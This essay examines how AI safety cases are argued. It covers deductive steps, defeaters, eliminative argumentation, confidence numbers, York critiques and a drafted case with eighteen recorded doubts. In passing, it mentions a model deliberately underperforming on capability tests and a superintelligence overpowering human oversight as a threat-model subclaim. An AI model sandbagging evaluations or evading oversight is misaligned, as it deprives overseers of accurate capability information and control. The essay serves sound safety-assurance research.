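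Even so, this side claim does not make the step deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby require an author who divides a claim to show that the list of parts is complete and that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is a 1% chance of disaster per year, and conventional and novel attacks each carry a 0.7% risk. Each risk is acceptable, but together they could come to 1.4%. In a similar example, Goemans and colleagues say they presume that acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. An inductive reading gives the author no particular reason to notice that assumption, which is a point in favour of the stricter standard.

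The template leaves two other side claims without evidence. One is that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the tests. The other is that there are only two main reasons why a test might understate a model's abilities: the testers did not try hard enough, or the model deliberately did badly. Goemans and colleagues admit that it is hard to show that any safety analysis is complete, and say that dealing with this uncertainty is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

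Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some steps cannot be made deductive. In their 2022 report, they put an upper limit on the probability that a case's main claim is false:

doubts about whether the steps are deductive + doubts about the evidence + doubts about whether the steps apply to this system.

The first term would be unnecessary if insisting on deduction closed every gap. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can survive any two faults. Past experience suggests that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible. An engineer could assume that there will be no third fault, which keeps the step deductive, or attach a defeater to record that the step is not deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the defeater because it is more explicit, but the chance of a third fault is the same either way.

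Their standard is therefore more useful for finding doubts about a safety case than for showing that none remain. A case whose author claims without evidence to have thought of everything deserves no more confidence than one that openly includes an inductive step.

### Listing the ways to be wrong

Another approach to safety cases is eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list the reasons why a system might be unsafe and try to eliminate them one by one. They become more confident that the system is safe as they eliminate more of these reasons. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein based the method on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal to establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason why it might be false.

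Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain eliminative argumentation with the example of a newly installed light. One could argue that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. An eliminative argument starts from the claim that the light is faulty, and then rules out a faulty bulb, a faulty switch and faulty wiring.

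Both arguments depend on the same side claim. To conclude that the light works after ruling out the three faults, we must assume that any faulty light has at least one of them. This is logically equivalent to assuming that the light works if the bulb, switch and wiring are in order. Eliminative argumentation therefore can't avoid the problem of completeness.

Raising objections can still change what people look for. In a longer version of the example, someone objects that all three parts might work now but fail soon. A person collecting evidence that the light works might never have considered this. Once the objection is recorded, the electrician has to add evidence about how long the parts will last, such as the fact that the bulb is an LED. Bloomfield and colleagues generally prefer positive arguments, but they use defeaters to guard against noticing only favourable evidence. They also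 mention reports of successful eliminative arguments about real systems.

Their rules for recording doubts put the burden of proof on the developer. Each claim is true, false or unsupported. If someone attaches a doubt to a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it become unsupported, even if nobody has investigated the doubt. In Verheij's system, by contrast, a possible exception changed nothing until people accepted it. A doubt that turns out to be justified usually leaves the claim unsupported rather than false. For example, showing that a list of hazards is incomplete does not show that the system is dangerous.

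The developer can then refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt as a residual risk if it is small enough to tolerate. Counting the doubts addressed is a poor measure of safety, because a developer could raise the total by listing trivial variations of the same objection. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge the search for doubts by how good the method was and how carefully people used it.

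### Putting numbers on confidence

In Goemans and colleagues' template, a claim with enough evidence counts as true. They acknowledge that developers will be surer of some claims than others, and suggest that future work could give each claim a probability and use these to calculate how confident to be in the whole case.

Safety researchers have tried for years to quantify confidence in safety arguments, with discouraging results. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published tests of 12 proposed methods. Bloomfield and Rushby report that five of these used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and two used other techniques. (Dempster–Shafer theory lets people leave some of their belief uncommitted instead of dividing it all between true and false.) Graydon and Holloway altered the examples that the methods' inventors had published, and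 found that every method could give implausible results. This is a good reason not to rely on a number alone to decide whether a system is safe, though it does not show that the methods always fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby have since proposed using numbers only for cases that people have already judged sound. If every step is deductive and the claims at the bottom are independent, the probability that those claims are all true is the product of their probabilities. If they may not be independent, subtracting the sum of the doubts about each claim from 1 gives a lower limit on that probability, which is Adams's bound again. The table assumes a case with 20 such claims.

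| Confidence in each claim | Product, if independent | Lower limit from adding the doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% |

Being 95% sure of each claim might sound impressive, but it is nowhere near enough for a case of this size.

The 2020 version of the proposal can greatly underestimate the doubt about a conclusion when a step is not deductive. For such steps, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding up the doubts about the subclaims, and they wrongly describe this as sound but often very cautious. If an engineer is certain of every subclaim but the step has a gap, the total is zero even though the conclusion may be false. Bloomfield and Rushby's later work corrects this by including doubt about the side claim in the total.

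Bloomfield and colleagues use the final number mainly to see which parts of a case need more evidence and to decide how much evidence to require for less dangerous systems, not to accept or reject a case. Goemans and colleagues state the limit on acceptable risk in words because a figure would suggest more precision than anyone could achieve.

### Evidence without an argument

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. One of their complaints concerns the template's claim about novel cyberattacks, which Goemans and colleagues support directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Although the template does give arguments for most of its other claims, this is a serious complaint.

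The evidence is that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a plan for revising the safety case and can take the model offline in an emergency. Even if all of this is true, the risk could still be unacceptable, because an attack might do its damage before anyone noticed, or the developer might be reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. Goemans and colleagues list both possibilities as defeaters but do not say how to answer them. To write out the missing argument, they would have had to claim that the developer will detect and stop a novel attack before it does unacceptable harm. People could then examine that claim, for instance by running an emergency drill.

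Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases rely too heavily on what happens around the time of release. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and that test flights are only one part of the argument for their safety. This lesson may be hard to apply to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that machine-learning systems may lack the deliberate design that would give engineers reasons to expect safe behaviour. Developers can document their choices of data and training methods, but these choices do not explain a model's behaviour the way an aircraft's design explains why it stays in the air.

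The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic worry. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (roughly, that they are bad for people's thinking) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This is a real danger, because whoever writes a safety case knows from the start what conclusion it is supposed to reach. It is one of the reasons Bloomfield and Rushby require authors to search for defeaters.

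Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They compare Greenblatt's criticism to safety engineers' own complaints about "paper safety", where the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the company wanted to do. Their reply describes how safety cases should work, but Greenblatt is worried about how companies will use them. Still, collecting evidence without an argument isn't a safe alternative, as the claim about novel attacks illustrates. Somebody has to decide what the evidence shows, and nobody else can check their reasoning unless they write it down.

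### Eighteen recorded doubts

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues give a detailed example of keeping doubts on record. They drafted a safety case for an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI agent to write software. The main claim sets a target of 1 in 10,000 for the probability of unacceptable harm and covers only three months. A table lists 18 defeaters, with the part of the case each one challenges, its status and how serious it is. Four of them follow, slightly reworded.

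| Doubt | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not define "basic situational awareness" precisely enough to test for it | Open | Moderate; a better definition could solve it |
| Nobody has explained where the target of 1 in 10,000 comes from | Open | Moderate |
| Two important claims rely on the same method of testing, not on independent methods | Open, acknowledged | High |
| Using the agent for a long time may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | Open | High; more evidence or better arguments cannot solve it |

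Seventeen of the 18 doubts are unresolved. The other is no longer active because the team replaced the part of the case that the doubt challenged. Eleven of the 18 concern an inability argument that the team took from a Google DeepMind safety case and plans to drop.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the company is hypothetical, the team had only 12 weeks, and much of the evidence the case would need has never been collected. The team did not expect the draft to be logically valid yet. The table is an example of good record-keeping, but readers can infer little from it about how a finished case would fare. Unlike a single confidence score, it lets them see that one doubt needs a definition, another needs independent tests, and a third may never go away.

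The doubt about employees challenges a side claim that the company has identified all the remaining risks. Bloomfield and Rushby's method requires this kind of completeness claim, and the team concede that no amount of evidence would establish it here. They may be too pessimistic about the risk of staff becoming careless, because a company could watch for signs of it. But they are right that such monitoring would not rule out every unforeseen change.

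Barrett and colleagues say that an unresolved defeater shows where a case needs more evidence or argument, but that cannot be true of a defeater that neither would resolve. If "high" means above the threshold for concern, the rules in Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report would also prevent the company from accepting the defeater as a residual risk. The company would have to change how it uses the agent, make a weaker claim or decide not to go ahead. In their draft, the team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in the evidence and further development that might justify deploying it later.

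### The evolution argument as an objection

The same team also tried the format on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their sketch has the main claim that building superintelligence with current techniques would cause a catastrophe, and four subclaims:

- Current techniques can produce superintelligence.
- The resulting system would not be aligned with human survival.
- It would overpower human oversight.
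- The first lethal failure would be final.

The evolution argument would belong under the second subclaim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, it would be a substitution, a step from a claim about one thing to a claim about something similar. To make the step deductive, Yudkowsky and Soares would need a side claim that natural selection and AI training are alike in every way that affects what goals they produce. MacAskill's point that developers can test and correct their systems is a defeater for that side claim. Until someone refutes his point, the side claim and any conclusion that depends on it are unsupported.

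The evolution argument works better as an objection to someone else's safety case. If a developer claims that training has given a model the intended goals, a critic could raise the argument as a defeater, and the claim would be unsupported until the developer answered it. Barrett and colleagues likewise note that the book's main claim could be either the conclusion of its own case or a defeater for the claim that advanced AI will be safe enough.

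An argument too weak to show that AI is dangerous can therefore still stop a developer from claiming to have shown that a model is safe. Under these rules, however, so can any uninvestigated doubt, even a silly one. The developer could answer the evolution argument with good evidence about this particular model's goals, without settling whether evolution is a good guide to AI in general.
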